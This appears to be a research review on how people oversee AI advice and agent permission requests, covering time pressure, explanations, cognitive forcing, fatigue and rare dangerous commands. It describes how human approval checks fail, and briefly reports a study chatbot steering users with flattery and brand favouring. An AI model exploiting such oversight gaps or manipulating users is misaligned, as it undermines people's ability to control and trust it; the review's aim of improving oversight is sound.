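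Rosbach and colleagues cite this study as a case of reduced reliance under time pressure, while a study of drone operators described below cites it as evidence that time pressure increases overreliance. The cited study's main results concern performance, which is only indirect evidence about reliance. Still, people with an aid mostly performed worse than the aid would have alone. If time pressure had made them copy the reliable aid much more often, their results should have improved, but they didn't in either experiment.

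Some older work did find that improvement. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* cites Rice and Keller (2009), who found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Whether greater reliance helps therefore depends on how often the advice is right. An agent that asks only when it is unsure is probably less reliable on those requests than on its work as a whole.

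The drone experiment comes closest to an urgent decision with lives at stake, although the attacks were simulated. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels decided whether to launch an attack. They had 15 seconds in some blocks and 4 in others, with or without an AI recommendation. If they ran out of time, the next situation appeared. After each choice, they saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

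Participants attacked in 96% of situations where an attack was clearly justified, in 2% where it was clearly wrong, and in 60% of the moral dilemmas, where attacking could harm civilians and holding back could endanger allied troops. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of time pressure or AI advice on these rates. But people could follow the AI more without changing the overall attack rate if it sometimes recommends attacking and sometimes holding back. Detecting overreliance would require separate results for the cases where the recommendation was wrong, which the study does not report.

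People did feel slightly less responsible with AI and under time pressure. The average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it, and 73.3 with 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 with 4 seconds. But people can feel slightly less responsible for a decision and still make the same one, so Salatino and colleagues go too far when they take the drop under time pressure as support for the idea that hurried people may rely too much on automated systems.

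### Which phase the clock cuts short

The effect of time pressure may depend on which part of the decision is shortened, which would reconcile these results. A person who gets only a short first look forms a weak view and follows the advice more readily. If the time for reconsidering is short instead, the person may keep their first answer because changing it takes effort. When the advice arrives with the case, the person has no first answer of their own, so they start from the recommendation and, if hurried, may not look beyond it.

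This account explains why Cao and colleagues found less reliance when they cut the time for the final decision. It also fits the alien experiment, where time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points when people saw the advice first and by 8 points when they answered first. When people answered first, time pressure applied to both phases, and the two effects may have partly offset each other. Swaroop and colleagues did not test time pressure on each phase separately, so their data cannot confirm this.

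Hua and colleagues limited how long people could look at photographs, but not how long they had to answer. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the photographs disappeared, participants judged whether both showed the same person, then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer. Participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after a 2-second look and in 14.8% after a 10-second look.

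People changed their answers more often after a shorter look, which looks like greater reliance on the system, but they also had more errors to correct. Calculated from the averages, about 37% of first answers were wrong after 2 seconds and about 32% after 10. The number of changes rose by roughly the same proportion, so a shorter look may have made people disagree with the system more often without making them more willing to switch to its answer when they disagreed. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that this explains at least part of the increase.

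People switched to the system's verdict more often when they were less confident in their first answer. Those who called that answer a guess switched in 30% of cases when the system was right and in 33% when it was wrong, while those who felt certain switched in 6.7% of cases either way. The photographs were gone, so people could not check the verdict and could only weigh it against their own confidence.

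It is unclear whether a short first look makes people accept more of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict reduced accuracy by 44% after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look. But each person saw only two of the system's errors per viewing time, and the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment with an easier set of faces showed the same pattern, which was also not significant.

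Two findings still don't fit the phase account. Cao and colleagues found that a shorter first look had different effects in different tasks. When Rieger and Manzey showed advice first, time pressure lowered performance even with a reliable aid, although copying the aid's advice would have raised performance.

### How long a check takes

These exceptions might arise because hurried people keep quick checks and skip slow ones. In the alien puzzle, people can confirm fairly quickly that a recommended medicine fits the rules, but to find out whether a better one exists, they have to work through the others. A second-best recommendation passes the quick check, so a hurried person is likely to accept it.

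An exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues is consistent with this. It covered the half of participants who overrelied most, on puzzles from the random mix with clocks. On hard puzzles, where finding the best medicine took more work, these people scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference to accuracy. The result comes from a small part of the sample, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than a finding.

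Luggage screening is different because the only way to check the aid is to search the image, which is also the task. Screeners who search anyway save no time by having advice, and a shorter search finds less. That could explain why hurried people did worse even with a reliable aid. In a related experiment, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*) covered the X-ray images and had people uncover them bit by bit with the mouse, to record how much they inspected. With 5 seconds instead of 10, people uncovered less of the images that contained no target. Hurried people therefore cut their checks short, but this does not show that the AI's advice caused them to stop.

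The phase account is better supported because Cao and colleagues varied the phases directly. The checking account is plausible, but it rests on comparing tasks that differ in many other ways. An experiment could distinguish between them by shortening each phase in turn, with some recommendations that take five seconds to check and others that take a minute.

The carry-over effect is another possible reason for the mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues, Hua and colleagues, Rieger and Manzey, and Salatino and colleagues all tested the same people with more and less time. When Swaroop and colleagues did the same, time pressure raised overreliance by 5 points when the advice came first, compared with 18 points when they used separate groups. The other studies may therefore also have underestimated the effect of time pressure, although a habit of rushing may carry over less when each case has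 its own strict time limit.

Carry-over might also affect real overseers, so time pressure could change their answers even to queries that aren't urgent. For example, an engineer who has spent the afternoon rushing through routine approvals might also rush a migration request that has no deadline.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

These experiments show much more about AI advice under time pressure than about explanations. Swaroop and colleagues always showed the recommendation and the explanation together, and Rosbach and colleagues presented the AI's estimate, the cell markings and the example images together. The face-matching system gave only a verdict, and people still changed their answers more often after a shorter look, so time pressure can change how people use AI advice even without an explanation.

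In the alien experiment, overreliance rose from 0.41 to 0.59 under time pressure. The experiment had no group that saw the same recommendations under the same time pressure but without explanations, so the rise doesn't show whether the explanation reduced or increased hurried people's overreliance. Suppose such a group had also started at 0.41. If time pressure had raised its rate to 0.70, the explanation would have reduced overreliance by 11 percentage points, but if the rate had risen only to 0.50, the explanation would have increased it by 9 points. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether a recommendation without an explanation would give similar results.

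Testing whether time pressure changes how explanations affect overreliance requires at least four groups, with and without explanations and with and without time pressure. The experiment measures how much explanations change overreliance under time pressure, minus how much they change it without time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) studied the related question of whether making an automated system more transparent can offset the effects of time pressure. Their participants accepted or rejected advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary, participants given 12 seconds caught fewer of the system's errors than those given 25.

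Such an experiment should also vary how long the explanation takes to read and check. In the alien puzzle, the explanation was a single symptom that people could quickly compare with the rules. The engineer can read the agent's three reasons for the migration in a few seconds, but may need several minutes to check whether the trial run used a recent copy of the data. The engineer can use the explanation to work out what to check if there is an hour to decide, but can only choose whether to believe it if there is one minute.

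## Whether people think about an explanation or only accept it

*Cognitive engagement* is the extent to which a person works through what an explanation claims, instead of taking its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. An engineer with an hour to decide on the database migration could read the agent's three reasons, find them sensible and approve. Opening the log of the trial run to find out how old the copy of the data was would show more engagement.

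Researchers have to infer whether people thought about an explanation, because they can't observe thinking directly. The signs are that people check the explanation's claims against the evidence, look at the material it describes, know more about the task afterwards, and reject wrong recommendations while still accepting right ones. Rejecting wrong recommendations matters most for a deference query, because people can show all the other signs without changing their decision. How long people take and how hard they say they worked are weaker evidence.

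### Time, gaze and learning

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people read a table of facts about a person and predicted an outcome, such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. The explanation appeared word by word so that people would read it, and the timer started only once it was complete. People with the extremely persuasive version still took much longer to answer but were no more accurate, so they may have spent the extra time puzzling over the exaggerated language.

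People's reliance on the AI rose most clearly with the neutral explanations, and the rise tapered off with the extreme ones. The researchers had expected reliance to increase as the wording became more persuasive. So an explanation doesn't need persuasive wording to raise reliance, and three calm sentences about a migration may be enough.

Gaze shows more directly what people attend to. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers or assistant managers, wore eye-tracking glasses while they reviewed AI suggestions for changing a shift plan. They saw six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. With explanations, they spent 24% of their looking time on the suggestions, up from 19%, and 65% on the shift plan, down from 73%. They accepted about the same number either way (4.50 of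 six with explanations and 4.44 without).

The paper suggests that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. People may instead have still needed to check it but done so less, because the explanations drew their attention from the evidence to the AI's account of it. Part of the shift probably occurred just because the suggestions came with more text to read. The study did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so it can't show whether looking less at the plan did any harm. An engineer who reads the sentence about the trial run instead of opening the log would show the same shift in attention.

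Another sign of engagement is *incidental learning*, which is what people learn about a task, without setting out to, while an AI helps them with it. Gajos and Mamykina studied it in 2022, and *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that people retained knowledge only when they actively considered the AI's recommendations rather than accepting them. An overseer who answers a single query may never need that knowledge again, but testing for it can still show whether the overseer was thinking. For example, an hour after the approval, a researcher could ask the engineer how old the copy of the data was.

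### Forcing people to think first

Buçinca and colleagues suggested that people often fail to engage with explanations because working through each one takes effort. In their account, people instead form a general view of how good the AI is and follow or ignore it on that basis. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to interrupt this kind of shortcut. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice as *cognitive forcing*, meaning interface features that make people think before they can accept a recommendation.

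They built three forcing designs for their task of finding the ingredient highest in carbohydrates:

- People had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion and explanation.
- People chose an answer alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image, before the suggestion and explanation appeared.

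For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, or had no AI.

Every time the simulated AI was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and proposed replacing the one with the second most. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could notice what was missing, but few did. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient in 27% of cases with forcing, compared with 8% with ordinary explanations and 49% with no AI.

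The 49% is a rough measure of how well people could do when they looked for themselves. Wrong advice with an ordinary explanation lowered that figure by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of those points, a little under half.

The details of people's answers suggest that forcing made them think, rather than only making them distrust the AI. Forcing lowered the overreliance rate by 16 percentage points, while the share of people who picked some other wrong ingredient hardly changed (27% and 26%), so nearly everyone who stopped following the AI must have found the right answer. If they had rejected the advice and then guessed, they would have been right only about one time in nine, because each list had about ten ingredients.

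Participants' own reports would not have shown this change. They rated the task as about equally difficult with forcing (2.84 out of 5) and with ordinary explanations (2.86). They also performed best when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked least, so a company that chose its approval screen by user ratings might pick one that leads people to approve more errors.

The gain also differed by *need for cognition*, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median score and measured how often they got the whole answer right, both the ingredient and its best replacement, when the AI was wrong. Forcing raised this from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

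Without forcing, though, enjoying mental effort did not protect people from wrong advice. With ordinary explanations, people high in need for cognition followed the wrong advice about the ingredient in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for the others. The others more often made a different mistake, and both groups found the right ingredient less than 10% of the time.

Another way to make people think is to leave out the recommendation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people high in need for cognition also gained more from explanations shown without a recommendation. An agent could describe the migration and the trial run and ask what to do, without proposing to go ahead.

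### When checking is worth the effort

Forcing is based on the idea that people's reluctance to think is a habit that a design must break. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) treat it more as a choice: people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. They ran five studies with 731 people. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

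This would explain why many explanations have no effect. In luggage screening, for example, checking the aid's answer means doing the whole task, so an explanation would save no effort.

A deference query usually meets this condition easily. Designing a migration from scratch might take the engineer three hours, and checking the agent's version far less. But the engineer can also accept without checking, which takes seconds. Checking is better than accepting if

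cost of checking < *q* × *p* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *L* is the loss from following a wrong one, and *q* is the share of wrong recommendations that the check would catch. Suppose that one such migration in 50 is harmful, that repairing the damage takes 200 hours, and that the check catches half of the harmful ones. Checking then saves two hours of expected repair work, so a five-minute check is easily worth it. Someone sorting pictures of meals loses almost nothing by being wrong, and may reasonably skip a check that the same person would make at work.

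The effect of a deadline on this balance is an inference from the account, not a finding of the five studies. A deadline rules out every option that takes too long, however worthwhile it would be. Suppose the engineer needs 30 minutes to check the migration without help, but only five with an explanation that gives the date of the copy and links to the log:

| Time available | Without the explanation | With the explanation | What the explanation changes |
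|---|---|---|---|
| A day | Check in 30 minutes | Check in 5 minutes | Saves 25 minutes |
| 15 minutes | Approve or refuse unchecked | Check in 5 minutes | Makes a check possible |
| 1 minute | Approve or refuse unchecked | Approve or refuse unchecked | Only how convincing the request looks |

If this is right, an explanation should reduce overreliance most when people have enough time to check the AI's advice with the explanation but not without it. With less time, they can't check the advice either way, so the explanation can only persuade them. Two experiments on explanations under time pressure could therefore reach opposite conclusions just because one allowed 15 minutes and the other allowed one minute.

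The content of the explanation also matters. The agent's sentence that a trial run "finished without errors" gives the engineer a reason to approve, but does not make the claim quicker to check. If the sentence also included the date of the copy and a link to the log, the engineer could check the claim more quickly.

### Forcing on plans, warnings and psychiatric risk

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) brought forcing closer to what an overseer does by testing it on plans, the lists of steps that an AI proposes to follow. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, people saw the AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a flaw, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any forcing questions, rated it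 again and wrote feedback. Accepting flawed work counted as overreliance.

Some participants had to pick a step and work out what the AI had assumed in it. Others had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed. People who looked for assumptions overrelied least, and significantly less than people who imagined a step failing or changing, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but the data support this only compared with the other question. Participants found the question about a failed step more helpful.

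The accuracy results conflict. In the raw figures, people who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, but a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people ranks them as the least accurate. The model reverses the order of all four groups. In the model, flawed plans also appear easier to judge than sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite. These reversals would occur if the model had counted wrong answers instead of right ones, but Ghosh and colleagues present it as a model of accuracy. Until someone resolves the conflict, the study gives little reason to expect either question to work better than no forcing.

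The two types of question also differed in how much they told people. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions about the assumptions behind each step of each plan, while the questions about a failed step came from a fixed template. An engineer asked what the agent assumed about the copy of the data learns from the question that the copy matters. The assumptions questions may therefore have worked partly as better explanations.

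Another study also suggests that giving people information can do as much as forcing them to think. De Jong and colleagues (2025) showed people only part of an AI's solution, so that they had to work out the rest. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people relied on wrong answers less than they did with no explanation, but the complete solution worked better still.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings by having 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them at set points, for example by favouring a brand or flattering them. Without warnings, people followed the steering in 71.7% of cases. When a separate program monitoring the conversation warned them at the moment of steering, they followed it in 53.7%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed the steering in 63.0% of cases, which did not differ significantly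 from either of the other results. Each group had only 30 people, so the written response may have helped or hurt somewhat, but there was no evidence that it helped.

The warnings also changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message. A study that measured engagement only by asking people to point out problems would have missed the change in behavior.

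The clearest failure of forcing comes from a study of psychiatric emergencies by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026), in which 373 people made decisions about patients' risk of violence with biased AI recommendations. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

One possible reason is that bias is hard to see in a single case. Someone who looks at the photograph of a meal can find the ingredient the AI missed. But a recommendation that overstates the danger from one group of patients may look reasonable for each patient, and thinking harder about that patient may not reveal the pattern. Forcing can only help people find errors they are able to find, so a test of forcing should first measure how well people do alone, as Buçinca and colleagues did. The engineer can find out that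 a copy of the data is stale if its date is in the log, but can't find a fault in the database software that nobody has come across before.

Forcing people to think may even do harm. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing increased automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence. The paper links this to the fatigue doctors develop from too many alerts.

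### Whether the thinking or the waiting helps

All forcing takes time, and the three designs in the meal study did not differ significantly in their effects, so we can't tell from that study whether people benefited from forming their own view or just from slowing down. The difference matters under a deadline, because an overseer may be able to form a view quickly but can't shorten a fixed wait.

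In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. They asked 398 people, in four groups, to write an essay about the four-day working week. The first group had no AI, and the second had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. In the third group, the chatbot acted only as a tutor until the person's draft stated a position and at least one argument for it. The fourth group also started with the tutor, but each person could have the chatbot write text after the same delay as someone in the third group, however little they had written. Sixteen people still had an empty page at that point. Afterwards, everyone judged eight passages, four of which contained an error, without AI help.

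People who had to write first later judged the passages faster than people who only waited, and were about as good at spotting the flawed ones. When they spotted an error, they were better at saying what kind it was. They had also sent the chatbot more messages while writing (7.7 on average, against 5.4). This suggests doing some of the work first has a benefit that waiting does not.

Delay alone, however, seems to have reduced copying as much as early thinking did. The chatbot's wording made up 47% of the average essay when people could use the writing feature immediately, 27% when they had to write first and 25% when they only had to wait.

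Two problems weaken the comparison. Su and colleagues recruited the wait-only group later, as a separate sample, so people were not randomly assigned to the groups being compared. Also, 34 of the 94 people in the wait-only group submitted their essays without ever getting the writing feature, 14 of them because of a timer fault, and not having the feature could by itself have reduced copying. The task, writing an essay and then judging passages, also differs from deciding on a recommendation.

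Still, unlike a fixed wait, the design lifts the restriction as soon as the person has done the work. An approval screen could do the same by enabling the approve button once the engineer has opened the log and entered the date of the copy. An engineer who knows where to look would lose very little time.

### Forcing when time is short

The evidence on forcing under time pressure is mixed. In the alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, hurried people overrelied less when they answered first, although they faced no penalty for running over time. Su and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model helped people on a critical-thinking task under time pressure, but could hurt when they had enough time. Delaying the AI's help may therefore be useful when people have enough time but harmful in an emergency.

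These results concern different outcomes, so they don't contradict each other. Someone who answers first may accept fewer of the AI's errors and still do worse overall, because answering first leaves less time for everything else.

The time that forcing takes also depends on the design. A 30-second wait delays the decision by that long, whatever the overseer does with it. That was already long for the meal task, where the whole study took about 15 minutes for 26 meals, or at most 35 seconds a meal. It would take up half the time of an overseer who had one minute to decide, and a driver about to take over the steering could not wait that long. Answering first takes as long as forming a view, which could be hours for the migration. A click takes a second, but people can click without thinking.

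A forcing feature seems most likely to work under a deadline if it takes only time that the overseer should spend anyway. In the 15-minute case above, the engineer needs about five minutes to answer a required question about the age of the copy, and answering it is a check the engineer should make anyway. With only one minute, the engineer can't answer properly and will probably enter a guess to get past the screen, or run out of time. If the system proceeds when nobody answers, the forcing feature has helped a harmful migration go through.

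People's dislike of forcing matters less when queries are rare, because an overseer who meets the extra step twice a year has little reason to resent it. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in fields like healthcare and law to tolerate friction more than consumers, who tend to abandon systems that demand effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A system that sends few queries, all about consequential actions, has already made much of that selection.

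People could also do some of the thinking before a query arrives. The engineer might decide in advance that no migration goes ahead without a trial on a copy less than a day old, and would then have only one fact to check when the request comes. There is little direct evidence that preparing people in this way helps. Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed some participants on manipulation tactics before the conversation instead of warning them during it, and any effect on how often they followed the chatbot could be due to chance. But after a general briefing, people still have to recognise the tactic when it appears, which most participants failed to do, whereas with a rule about the age of the copy, the engineer knows exactly what to look up.

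## Single decisions and rare dangerous cases

"Rare" can describe three different situations. An overseer may only ever get one request and so face a *single-shot decision*, which a person makes once, without similar decisions to learn from. An overseer may get a request about twice a year. Or an overseer may get 60 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, so that only the *critical event*, a request whose approval would do harm, is rare.

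Each situation probably leaves the overseer differently prepared:

| The overseer is asked | Practice | Expectation | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | None with this agent | Comes from general beliefs about AI | High, because the request is new |
| Twice a year | Fades between requests | Rests on a few old cases | High, but some goes on remembering how to check |
| 60 times a day | Plenty, mostly at approving | The next request will be harmless too | Falls as approvals pile up |

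The standard experiment on explanations matches none of these rows, because AI errors are far more common in its long series of trials than dangerous requests are in a real stream of requests.

### Do long series cause the overreliance they measure?

People who make 50 decisions in a row may tire and start accepting whatever the AI recommends. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, raised this worry about seven earlier papers, including the meal study by Buçinca and colleagues, that had found overreliance in series of 20 to 50 tasks.

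If long series cause overreliance, it should grow as the series goes on and be lower in short sessions. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose the occupation of each biography's subject from a list of five. A simple statistical model suggested an answer every time, and some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the suggestion. Some participants did all 50 biographies in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, using links sent by WhatsApp. Each set of five contained exactly one wrong suggestion, so the researchers could measure overreliance ten times.

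In the single session, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first set to 60% in the last. People also sped up, and those without explanations went from about 24 seconds per biography to 10.

Short sessions did not clearly reduce overreliance. On the fitted trend, people in short sessions started about 10 percentage points more overreliant than people in the single session, and if they had explanations, their overreliance rose just as fast. Overreliance fell slightly, from about 56% to 51%, only among people with short sessions and no explanations. But each of the four conditions had only about a dozen people, and when Zhang and colleagues compared one overall figure per person, none of the differences between conditions was significant.

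The experiment therefore leaves the question open. Fatigue could explain the rise, but people may also come to trust an AI more as they use it, which would happen in ordinary work too. The short sessions may not have been restful, since participants complained about how many there were. Ten sessions of five decisions still add up to 50 with the same AI, so no participant was in the position of an overseer who gets one request.

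For that overseer, the starting level matters more than the rise. Participants accepted nearly half of the wrong suggestions in the first set, which took about two minutes in the single session. Some would have picked the wrong occupation anyway, but we can't tell how many because no group worked alone. People are very unlikely to tire within two minutes, so fatigue probably doesn't explain most of the overreliance.

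Overreliance also differs consistently between people. In the alien experiment, Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would overrely in the second half of a 20-minute session from who had done so in the first half. This is compatible with a rise like the one in the biography study, because everyone's rate can go up while the same people still overrely most. The outcome of a single decision may therefore depend a lot on who is on duty.

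### Practice and long gaps

People also learn how the AI and its explanations work over a long series of decisions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports maze studies that support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking. Participants first answered ten practice questions with the AI, which was wrong on two, and then thirty more, on which it was wrong six times. For the hardest mazes, both phases were half as long. In the first study, explanations reduced overreliance only on those mazes.

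An engineer who gets a first request from an agent has had no such practice. They have never seen the agent make a mistake and don't know what its explanations look like when it is wrong. Explanations may therefore help less on a first request than they did after practice.

Practice can also build too much trust. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to make the system credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Everyone saw the ten right suggestions first, so the experiment can't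 show how much those suggestions affected the later ratings. An overseer who hasn't seen a run of correct suggestions might be warier.

There is much less evidence about overseers who answer a request every few months. The closest evidence comes from aviation, where the Flight Safety Foundation quotes pilots who think that skills suffer when crews seldom fly by hand. One, who checks other pilots' flying, said that most of them don't check the automation against the raw data. These are opinions rather than measurements, and flying by hand is a physical skill. An engineer who last checked a migration six months ago can probably still read a log but may need a few minutes to find it, which would matter a great deal only if there were a deadline.

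### One dangerous command among harmless ones

When requests come constantly, attention can fall within half an hour. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), participants spent 30 minutes on a task in which the automation failed only once. Some had to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and monitor its engines, and more of them noticed the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People with a very simple watching task showed the same decline, but people who only monitored the simulated engines noticed the failure equally well early and late. A developer who approves commands while trying to finish other work is more like the people with three tasks.

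In August 2026, Anthropic published a much larger experiment with one critical event per person. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and answered an agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester chose.

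Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, so the overreliance rate was 86.4%. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This design has advantages over the usual series of decisions. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so nobody could learn from earlier ones to look out for it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for, so they had no special reason to expect danger. With this many people, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way.

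The testers, however, had nothing at stake. The code was not theirs, and they could reasonably assume that a mistake in a test environment would hurt nobody, which would make them more willing to approve. Knowing that someone was evaluating them probably made them more careful, and it is hard to say which influence was stronger.

The fall from 17% to 5% also has more than one possible cause. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command. If it came after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, and they may have been careless from the start. Placing the command at random would rule out this explanation.

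Anthropic also gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of the prompts in Claude Code. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, late in a session they were almost as likely to approve a dangerous command (95%) as a harmless one (97%).

Anthropic had an interest in a low score for human reviewers, because it published the study to support its decision to replace most human approvals with an automatic check. The decline over a session is easier to believe because the 1996 experiment, which was not run to support a product, found a similar one. The 13.6% figure depends on the commands and the environment, so it may not apply to other settings.

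Two smaller studies described earlier found lower rates when harmful requests were common:

| Study | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 55.0% |
| Yan, approving every action separately | 39% | 40.3% |
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 86.4% |

The participants, the tasks and the harmful requests all differed, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. But Anthropic chose commands meant to be obviously dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch.

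### What approval rates can show

Users now approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. But if fewer than 3% of prompts should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of them, so we can't tell careful users from careless ones by the rate alone.

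The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes what the agent intends to do. It is also easier to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. The gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands therefore suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't show that they are better at catching dangerous ones.

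Developers who approve an agent's actions carelessly don't seem to be careless in general. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but knowing about the danger was evidently not enough to make people check.

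Many users have stopped seeing some or all of the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents handling files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. An agent that stops asking after many such approvals might also fail to ask about a dangerous command.

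None of these figures measures the effect of an explanation. Anthropic's experiment did not compare prompts with and without explanations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes the problem to uninformative prompts in 31 of its reports, because a prompt usually shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains. Hossain and colleagues got people to approve fewer harmful requests by describing the effect of each action, but half of the requests in their study were harmful. It is unknown whether the same description would still help someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands.

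### Why people miss what they seldom see

Psychologists have studied rare critical events for much longer in visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in X-ray images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the *low-prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare can raise the miss rate from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

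The effect also appears in experts' real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of all cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six.

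The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. If anything, this should have made them less careful, but they found more of the cancers.

When targets are rarer, the main change is that people want more evidence before they report one. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Most compared people's performance when about half of the images contained a target with their performance when only 2% to 5% did. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high. The shift was also larger when people were told after every image whether they had been right, feedback that overseers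 often don't get.

A higher threshold is often sensible. Suppose that 80% of an agent's harmful requests involve a file outside the project, and so do 5% of its harmless ones. If half of all requests are harmful, a request with this warning sign is harmful 94% of the time. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a request with the sign is harmful 1.6% of the time, so an overseer who ignores the sign will nearly always be right. Ignoring it can still be a bad choice, because at that 1.6% rate the five-minute check in the earlier migration example would save about an hour and a half on average.

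The right threshold for a deference query is lower than for a routine prompt, because the agent asks when it is unsure, and harm should be more common in those cases. But overseers may not adjust their threshold. *Detecting rare targets*, from the British security research centre CREST, reports that people's expectations about targets build up slowly and are influenced more by long experience than by recent cases. An engineer who has approved thousands of harmless commands will probably expect the migration request to be harmless too.

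People also adjust to how common each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So an overseer who has learned to catch deletions might still miss a kind of harmful request that has never come up before.

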